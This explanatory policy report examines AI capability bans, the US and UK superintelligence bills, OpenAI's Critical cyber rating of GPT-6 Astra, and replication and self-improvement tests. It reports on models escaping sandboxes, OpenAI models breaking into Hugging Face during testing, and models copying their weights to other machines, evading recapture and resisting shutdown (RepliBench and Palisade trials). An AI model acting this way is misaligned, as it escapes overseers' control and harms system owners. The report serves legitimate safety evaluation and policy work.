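# Detecting a prohibited AI capability only after the model has been trained

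## Why is a banned AI capability usually found only after training?

An AI capability ban forbids people to build or possess an AI system that can do some stated thing. Current proposals concentrate on a few abilities. One is self-improvement, in which a system makes itself or its successors more capable with little or no human direction. Another is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The broadest is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement asking governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty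 to that end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence.

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone competently prompts, tunes and equips it, whether or not it normally does those things. Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it, so the model has to exist first. If merely possessing a model with a banned capability is an offence, a developer may commit that offence before anyone, including the developer, knows the model has the capability.

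### How developers make a model

The AI systems in question are built on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers collect and clean the data, then begin pre-training, the first large training run, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they combine the model with other software, some of it called scaffolding, which lets the model plan, keep notes, browse the web and run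 programs.

A growing share of capability gains now comes from the later stages of development and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so there is no obvious point at which a model is finished.

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. They give a figure of 3 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training methods also improve, by a factor of about three a year on the trend they use, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run three times as large with the previous year's methods. Effective compute is the number of FLOP that older methods would have needed for the same result.

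During a training run, developers save checkpoints, each a copy of the model's weights at that point. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a checkpoint has a working model that they can question, train further or copy.

In ordinary software, a programmer who wants a program to copy itself writes a function that does the copying, and a reviewer can find that function, read it and delete it. In deep learning, the method behind current models, nobody writes such a function. The training algorithm runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a think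 tank, says that models "are grown, not built". In pre-training, the target is often just the next word of a text, and the model picks up skill at chemistry or programming because it helps with the prediction. Researchers also cannot reliably read the skills off the weights afterwards, because the techniques for doing so rest on heavy simplifying assumptions.

Developers do have some control over what a model learns. They reward models for solving mathematics and coding problems because they want models that can solve them, and a company that trains a model on research tasks should expect it to get better at research. Bengio and colleagues also cite work in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But developers cannot set in advance how capable a model will become. A ban on self-improvement sets a limit on general skill at programming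 and research, which every leading developer is trying to raise, and filtering out one subject does little to restrict that skill.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given thing, and its value depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company handles dangerous capabilities, testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding they have. They start with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. Expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies can follow. Even then, OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding keeps improving. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*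 (2025) describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The flaw was more a gap in the model's refusals than a new skill, but testing before release had missed it.

### Acts, inputs and properties

Lawmakers can regulate acts, such as defrauding people with a chatbot or selling a model without testing it. They can also regulate inputs, such as the number of chips a company may link together, the FLOP a training run may use, or the data that may go into it. A capability ban instead regulates what the finished system could do, even if nobody ever asks it to.

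Only rules about a model's properties have the timing problem. Under a capability ban, even a developer who wants to obey cannot be sure when a training run begins whether it will end in a breach. Under other kinds of rules, the offender could have known in time, even if the authorities discover the offence late. A company that sells an untested model knows at the time of sale that it has not tested it, and an engineer planning a training run can multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the number of days to check whether the total breaks a limit.

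Many older laws regulate a product's properties without this difficulty. Limits on lead in toys, for example, apply to selling them, so a manufacturer can make a batch, test it and scrap it if it fails. Much AI policy has followed the same pattern. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes a first wave of policy, including the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, that concentrated on checks before wide deployment. Developers can then test a model after making it and act on the result before releasing it. If the law bans making the model at all, a developer whose finished model fails the test has already broken it.

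Some people would regulate only the uses of AI, which would avoid the problem because no rule would cover a model's properties. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, gives the usual reply that many industries combine rules at several stages of a product's life, and that developers can do things users can't, such as changing the training data or teaching a model to refuse. This is a fair argument for placing duties on developers, but a weaker one for tying those duties to a model's capabilities, since changing the data and teaching refusals are things developers do.

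### The timing argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The ban attaches to a property: nobody may create or hold a system with capability C.
2. Developers and regulators establish whether a system has C by testing it.
3. A test needs a system to run on.
4. So by the time a test first shows C, a system with C exists, and the breach came before its proof.

This reasoning is hard to fault, but it shows that a capability ban cannot prevent harm only if forecasts fail, tests during training come too late, and the model's existence is already harmful. A regulator could stop a run because of a good forecast or a test on a weaker system along the way. Discovery after training may also come early enough if the banned model can be kept secure for a week without hurting anyone.

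The explanation with the most published support is that a model's abilities cannot be forecast reliably before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the trained system can do, but they use compute as a proxy because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a new AI's abilities "before it is trained". They define superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and then presume that anyone who trains above their compute limits without permission is trying to build it. Bengio and colleagues hold that developers "cannot always predict" what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and CFG warns against inferring the next model's abilities from those of the last. The words "confidently" and "always" leave room for forecasts that are right more often than chance, and a regulator willing to accept false alarms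 can act on much less than confidence.

Testing during training gives useful warning only if it catches a checkpoint that falls slightly short of capability C, because a checkpoint that has C is already a banned system. Developers therefore have to test often. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, raising training compute by no more than three times at each step and testing after every step. Whether a threefold step is small enough depends on how steeply capability rises within it. Tests on pre-training checkpoints can also miss capabilities that reinforcement learning and tools add later. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "elicitation failure" for cases in which developers find it harder to elicit the capabilities their models will have downstream.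 A base model could pass its tests and still gain C months later, without any new pre-training run.

The claim that a dangerous model's existence is already harmful is based on how easily models can be copied and moved. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and developers typically save many checkpoints and store copies of the weights on many machines. Nobody has yet found a way for a regulator to verify that a developer has deleted a banned model. CFG adds the risks of theft and accidental release, citing the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. The decisive point for Scher and colleagues is that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control the running of models as well as their training, which takes more invasive measures.

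Each of these can lead to harm, but none is harmful in itself, since weights on a disconnected drive do nothing. How safe it is to wait until after training to test for a capability depends on the developer's security and on the capability, because a model able to break out of its test environment may be dangerous during the evaluation.

### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public. Its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework is company policy, and the proposed bans do not depend on hacking skill. But the Critical threshold resembles a ban in one respect, because its duties begin during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model.

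Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after testing Astra over the previous few days, the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was a first under the framework.

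The evidence OpenAI published with the verdict came from automated tests and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led trials, it escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

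These tests don't show when Astra acquired the skill, which it may have had for some time before anyone measured it. Still, OpenAI made the finding before releasing the model and with some of its training still to come. OpenAI also had reason to expect a Critical model at some point, because in February it had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. But in its August and September posts, it credits evaluations and expert judgement with identifying Astra as that model, and mentions no forecast from before Astra's training.

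Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard itself, and the framework does not require it to delete the model. Models "forecasted to reach" Critical need extra safeguards during development, and if forecasts show severe risk before release, OpenAI is to choose a checkpoint partway through development at which to assess the model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way.

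OpenAI only partly halted development in the meantime. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. These steps were partly a response to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout under the new controls. OpenAI applied the label Critical only on 1 September, in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so the duty to halt development never clearly took effect.

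## What do the proposed bans forbid, and when do they apply?

The proposals to ban AI capabilities range from short public statements to bills with dozens of sections. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, agreed in Beijing on a list of red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on such limits internationally by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later. It called for a prohibition, and tens of thousands of people signed it. In September 2026, legislators introduced bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament.

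A developer trying to obey any of these bans would need to know what it forbids, when a breach occurs, and who decides whether one has occurred.

| Text | What it forbids | Moment of breach | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | AI systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, among other things | When such a system exists | National regulators, in outline only |
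| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nothing directly; it urges governments to agree on limits | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | During development, with no stated starting point | Left open |
| US bill, permanent ban | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | During development, or on getting hold of a system | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
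| US bill, temporary pause | Training or modifying systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | When the work takes place | The same department |
| UK draft, superintelligence | Work meant to develop superintelligence, or reckless about that risk | When the work takes place, even if it fails | Government inspectors, then a court |
| UK draft, precursors | Automating AI research; ignoring official precautions | When the work or the neglect takes place | Government inspectors, then a court |

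### The red lines and the Statement on Superintelligence

The scientists in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit applies to what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself on its own violates it even if it never has. Their limit on power covers only actions a system takes to unduly increase its own power, so a model that could take such actions but doesn't is within the limit.

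It is less clear whether the replication line applies to a model alone or to a model in its setting. The same weights may be unable to copy themselves on a computer with no network connection, but able to do so on one with internet access and a budget for renting servers. If the setting counts, a developer can comply by isolating the machine, and can test the model there before deciding whether to connect it. If only the weights count, isolation doesn't help, and the model may already have crossed the line by the time it can be tested. The word "system" suggests that the setting counts. But a line that developers could comply with by disconnecting a machine would offer little protection once somebody stole the weights.

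The organisers of the Global Call gave examples of possible red lines, including a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. If such a ban covered only deployment, a developer could comply by testing a finished model and shelving it if it had the capability, but this would not be enough if the ban also covered development.

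The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit the development of superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Because the ban covers development, a company could breach it long before finishing such a system. Breaches would be hard to recognise, because a large training run looks much the same whether it produces a superintelligence or a slightly better chatbot. A company that has announced it is building superintelligence would be an easy case. If a company claims only to be improving its products, somebody has to judge where the work is heading, and the statement leaves that to legislators.

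The earlier open letter of 2023, which *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, had the same weakness. It called on laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which, taken literally, required them to know how powerful a system would be before training it. The moratorium bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. Inspectors could enforce this without forecasting a model's abilities, because they can see a building site. However, the bill would hold back harmless AI as well as dangerous AI.

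### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, before its full text was public. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass, since Republicans control Congress and President Trump has resisted federal oversight of AI.

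The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined artificial superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, applies the term to a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains and does not mention modification. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill itself may still include the language on modification, since a press release only paraphrases a bill.

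Changing "match" to "exceed" means that a model must be better than humans across most domains to be banned, which is a much higher bar. Models already on sale arguably match most people at writing, translating and programming, so an opponent of the bill could fairly complain that the earlier wording bans products in daily use. But neither wording specifies whether to compare the model with an average adult, a professional or the best specialist in each field, or how to divide cognition into domains that can be counted, so two careful evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it was legal.

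The words "can easily be modified" would make the breach happen earlier in development. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training with a base model that does not meet the definition but would after a few weeks of reinforcement learning. Those words would make the otherwise lawful base model a prohibited system before that further training, when it is less dangerous.

Violations are harder to prove when a ban also covers models that can easily be modified to reach the prohibited level. An evaluator can either modify the model until it reaches that level, which creates the prohibited system, or forecast what the modification would achieve. "Easily" also needs a measure, because modifications range from a clever prompt to an afternoon of fine-tuning to a reinforcement learning run costing millions of dollars. Still, competent evaluators already try to establish something close to this through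 elicitation. Without this provision, developers would have a reason to present a weak version of a strong model.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the forbidden acts. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison if they break the law recklessly. Recklessness ordinarily means taking a serious risk without justification, so an executive who took reasonable care and was surprised by the finished model would have a defence. A court can examine what that executive knew or ignored before the training run started without knowing exactly what the model could do at each moment. The model itself would be illegal whatever its makers had known, but only testing could establish that it was superintelligent.

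The sponsors have been less consistent about abilities short of superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In the one-page summary, the new agency instead supervises the removal of such abilities. At the bill's introduction, Casar promised that it would immediately halt other abilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, which amounts to self-improvement. Whether the law bans an ability or requires its removal affects when the law applies. A duty to remove begins when somebody finds the ability, so a developer can train a model, test it, retrain it and still comply. That could work for a separable skill, but it is much harder to see how a developer would remove skill at AI research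 from a model without removing most of its skill at programming.

A developer can work out before training whether the bill's temporary pause would apply, because the pause depends on training compute. The Standard reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust each year, and would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Counting integer operations presumably stops developers from escaping the limit by changing the format of their numbers. On the figures that Scher and colleagues use, 10²⁵ operations is about three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and would take roughly 3,700 H100 chips one month. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased, so the rule also covers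 the later stages of training that a limit on pre-training alone would miss.

After the pause, developers would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The bill would therefore rely mostly on the pause and the approvals to prevent a superintelligence, as opposed to punishing its makers. How well they prevent one depends on how well compute predicts capability, which it does imperfectly.

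The department would also supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, and could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. These powers are useful only after prevention has failed. They are a sensible fallback, particularly since the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and might find a prohibited one early. But the bill covers both models that merely outperform people across most domains and systems that could overthrow the federal government. Officials could probably delete a model that only outperforms people, if its developer cooperated and it had no access to other machines. An order to destroy a system capable of overthrowing the government might be impossible to carry out.

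### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government does not regard the bill as the right approach, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers remained open to narrower measures against national security risks. The second reading, a bill's first full debate, was due on 13 November 2026. Bills of this type very rarely become law because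 they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as any AI system able to do serious damage to national security because it can disable, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes the same definition from the bill before Parliament.

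The definition depends on whether a system threatens the authorities, however intelligent it is. A system that was better at mathematics than any living person would be lawful if it posed no such threat, while a specialised hacking system might be banned if it could disable enough police and military networks. The definition covers the danger people fear, but it is extremely hard to test because nobody can run a trial in which a model tries to neutralise the British army. An assessor would have to reason from smaller tests and judge how well the authorities would cope. That judgement could change if the police improved their defences, even if the model stayed the same.

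Little in the draft depends on that judgement. Under section 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop or facilitate a superintelligence, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. A prosecutor must prove intent or recklessness, but not that a superintelligence ever existed. Only the separate offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence requires proof that one existed.

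The draft then regulates what it calls precursors. A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to a process contributing to superintelligence. The home secretary must list compute as one and may add others. Large suppliers that the home secretary designates must record who receives compute, how much, and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Every supplier must report any suspicion that a customer is using compute to commit an offence. The draft doesn't limit how much compute anyone may use.

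A precursor skill is an ability whose growth indicates that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money or other financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as chemical weapons. A system has such a skill if it can use the skill independently, with people at most supervising it nominally, supplying resources or carrying out its directions. The list omits autonomous replication, although Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be able to replicate itself. It still covers much of what replication requires, since a system could run copies of itself on computers it had broken into or rented with money it had earned. The home secretary could also add replication to the list with Parliament's approval.

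A precursor accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely, and the list of these objectives must include automated AI research. Section 14 makes it a crime to pursue one intentionally, with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence. Individuals face up to life in prison, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft treats self-improvement as a project that people undertake, so developers know when they begin whether they are pursuing it.

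Research counts as automated if the AI system materially influences the aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for the approval of research. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law by having an engineer approve every stage without properly reviewing it.

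Section 13 also requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in the precursor skills. These must include filtering training data, making sure that training does not reward the relevant behaviour, and managing general abilities that might carry over into the skills. Before making the rules, the home secretary must lay before Parliament an explanation of how each precaution is meant to reduce the risk, and must review it at least every six months. A company that skips a prescribed precaution without a reasonable excuse is in breach, whatever its model can do.

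If a person's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, section 8's rule on recklessness presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. An improvement is material if an expert evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence reasonably available at the time. So a developer may learn from tests on a finished model that the law presumes its work was dangerous. To convict, the prosecutor must still show that the developer failed to give the risk proper thought, or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped. Individuals can also defend themselves by proving that they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps. The home secretary must set up a scheme that protects people who report accidental results.

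Officials can intervene before anyone commits an offence. Inspectors may enter business premises if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is about to commit one, and may operate and test a model without letting the developer watch. The home secretary may suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that a breach is likely and that continuing it could contribute to a superintelligence. An emergency direction requires no breach, only a reasonable belief that the direction is necessary and that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that materially threatens national security. It lasts up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it.

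After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of everything used in or produced by the offence, including partially trained models and hardware. It must then order the destruction of these items, except any it needs to keep for evidence or investigation. Until then, the home secretary may order the developer to preserve the relevant data and systems, so a prohibited model could remain on the developer's disks by government order until the end of a criminal trial.

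### Can a ban on an outcome take effect in time?

A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the British bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". The usual objection to such a law is that it applies only once the outcome has occurred. If a superintelligence is defined by its ability to overwhelm the authorities, and the only conclusive proof is that it has done so, nobody will be left to enforce the law by the time it applies. Many criminal laws apply after the harm and still deter people, but they rely on police and courts that survived the crime. A ban defined this way may also fail to deter a developer that doesn't expect its system to meet the definition.

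The objection is too strong as a criticism of the British text, which refers to a system that "can cause" serious damage. An expert could conclude from lesser evidence that a system has this ability, just as an engineer can declare a bridge unsafe before it falls. But the expert needs an agreed method for drawing that conclusion. This is harder to establish for AI than for bridges, because engineers know a great deal about how bridges collapse and nobody has observed an AI system defeating a government.

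Defenders of such a ban reply that a legislature can define the steps that lead to the outcome and forbid those. Nuclear law is the natural model, because governments control enriched uranium long before anybody has a bomb, and Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But physicists know how much enriched uranium a weapon needs, so inspectors can tell how close a country is to having one. Nobody can say what combination of compute and hacking skill adds up to a superintelligence, or whether the four skills in the British draft are the right ones. The draft allows for this by letting the home secretary extend its lists, which is prudent, but developers would face a criminal law that could change every few months.

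Under the precursor approach, developers would still have to test a model to find a precursor skill in it, so discovery would still come late. But it would concern a weaker system. A government that learns of a jump in hacking skill a month late has a serious problem, but one it can still deal with. This is probably the best argument for precursors, and it holds only if the precursor threshold is far enough below the prohibited one that a single training run won't cross both.

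The drawback is that the draft would cover a broad range of models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found to be much better than its predecessors at breaking into software, would very probably show a material improvement in a precursor skill. If OpenAI had trained it in Britain under the draft, the presumption of substantial risk would have applied, although few people think Astra could neutralise the police. Supporters of a ban may welcome that restraint on current models, and the US sponsors openly want a pause. But legislators should know that most of the bill's practical effect would fall on existing laboratories, even though the machine it prohibits is hypothetical.

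Precise limits also have a drawback. A developer can check a limit of 10²⁵ operations or a score on a hacking test in advance, but neither measures the danger directly, and a company can stay under the number while its models become more dangerous. A ban that names the danger itself, such as the disempowerment of humanity, avoids this problem, but engineers cannot apply it in their daily work. Both bills combine the two kinds of limit, and the British draft also leaves much to judgement in between. Official tests count as evidence of a material improvement but are never conclusive, so a company could pass every one and still face prosecution. Because the maximum penalty is life imprisonment, cautious companies would probably stop well short of the limit or move their training abroad, where the draft's offences would not cover work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom.

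## How is each banned capability tested for?

To enforce any of these bans, officials need a pass-or-fail test. Autonomous replication is best suited to such a test, because a second copy of a model either runs on another computer or it doesn't. Self-improvement is harder to test because it depends on what a whole company achieves with a model. Nobody has found a way to measure superintelligence.

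### Autonomous replication

The best-known test is *RepliBench*, released in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute started from the outcome it feared, a model spreading across the internet, and worked backwards to four abilities the model would need. The model would have to extract its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to those machines while evading attempts to regain control of it.

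The Institute divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 65 tasks by its main count (a caption in the same post gives 86). In one family, the model must open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must copy a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In one of the harder families, the model must install copies of itself across a network of machines, and a copy must then try to do the same. The tasks run in a sealed environment that simulates outside services, such as payment processors, where possible.

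When the UK AI Security Institute ran seven leading models through these tasks, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is generous, because if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has an even chance of passing. The score is a reasonable test of whether a model can do something at all, but a poor guide to whether it could do it without being caught, since nine failed break-ins would probably attract attention. The models handled cloud providers' websites well, but all of them failed a simulated identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up installations that would last.

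The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later tracked 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing themselves and keeping their access. The Institute considered models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in sequence undetected.

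A model that can't do one of the necessary steps in RepliBench probably can't replicate itself, so a developer could use a failure as evidence that it is complying with a ban, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Success on each step separately doesn't show that a model can do them all in a row. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure and better defences would lower it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) still combines success rates on tasks such as finding weights and copying files, and treats the result as an effective estimate of the ability to self-replicate.

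Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested most of the sequence in a single test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told a model to break into another machine, copy a complete model and its supporting software there, and start it up. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but its successor GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

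These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 to 72% and for GPT-5.4 to about 15%. Excluding them is right for a ban on capability, because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. A bigger limitation is that the Anthropic and OpenAI models copied the weights of Qwen3.5, a freely available model, because Palisade had no access to the companies' own weights. The trials therefore measured skill at breaking in and installing a model, but not at stealing closely guarded weights.

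The open models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics chip, succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, Air and colleagues gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human involvement. Each copy broke into the next machine by a different route.

However, the researchers had planted a single weakness in each target machine, and the machines had no defences such as intrusion detection. The instructions named the target, which also had the expensive chips the copy needed. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who had no part in the study,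 compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Palisade has published its code and records, so other groups can rerun the trials or harden the targets.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as replication. In a 2025 study that Air and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues reported that a model copied itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the target machine. RepliBench, from the same year, also covers money, security and persistence, and its results suggested that models fell short of autonomous replication. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged that both studies were reasonably good at measuring what they claimed to measure, but were more cautious about their coverage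 and how well the results would carry over to the real world. Because the two studies' results conflicted, they rated the overall evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". Their search for studies ended in August 2025, before the Palisade trials, so the rating is of little use for judging current models.

Fewer models count as able to self-replicate when the definition requires more abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working copy on other machines without human supervision, and does not require obtaining money or escaping recapture. In one of its experiments, an agent runs a service while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down, to see whether the agent copies itself to keep the service going. This mostly measures the agent's tendency to replicate under pressure rather than its ability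 to replicate.

The leading American developers have given replication a smaller role in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it among its thresholds for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. A government that banned replication could not rely on the companies' release decisions to catch it and would have to require the tests itself.

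### Self-improvement

The direct test of self-improvement is to have a model build its successor unaided and check whether the successor is better. For a leading model, this would take months and a huge number of chips, and running the test would mean doing what the ban is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore measure substitutes, such as performance on research tasks or how much of a company's work AI does.

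How much a model speeds up research also depends on where it is used. The same model could speed up research a great deal at one company and barely at all at another that has far fewer chips for running experiments and fewer staff to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where the model Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

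Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If programming takes half of a company's research time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double research speed. If programming took 70% of the time, making it three and a half times as fast would double research speed.

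Anthropic also sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In September 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not met it. This kind of threshold measures something close to what people fear, which is AI progress too fast for anyone to follow. But under Amdahl's law, a company could cross it with an unchanged model by hiring more reviewers or buying more chips. If a law banned models that met the threshold, the same weights could therefore be legal at one company and illegal at another.

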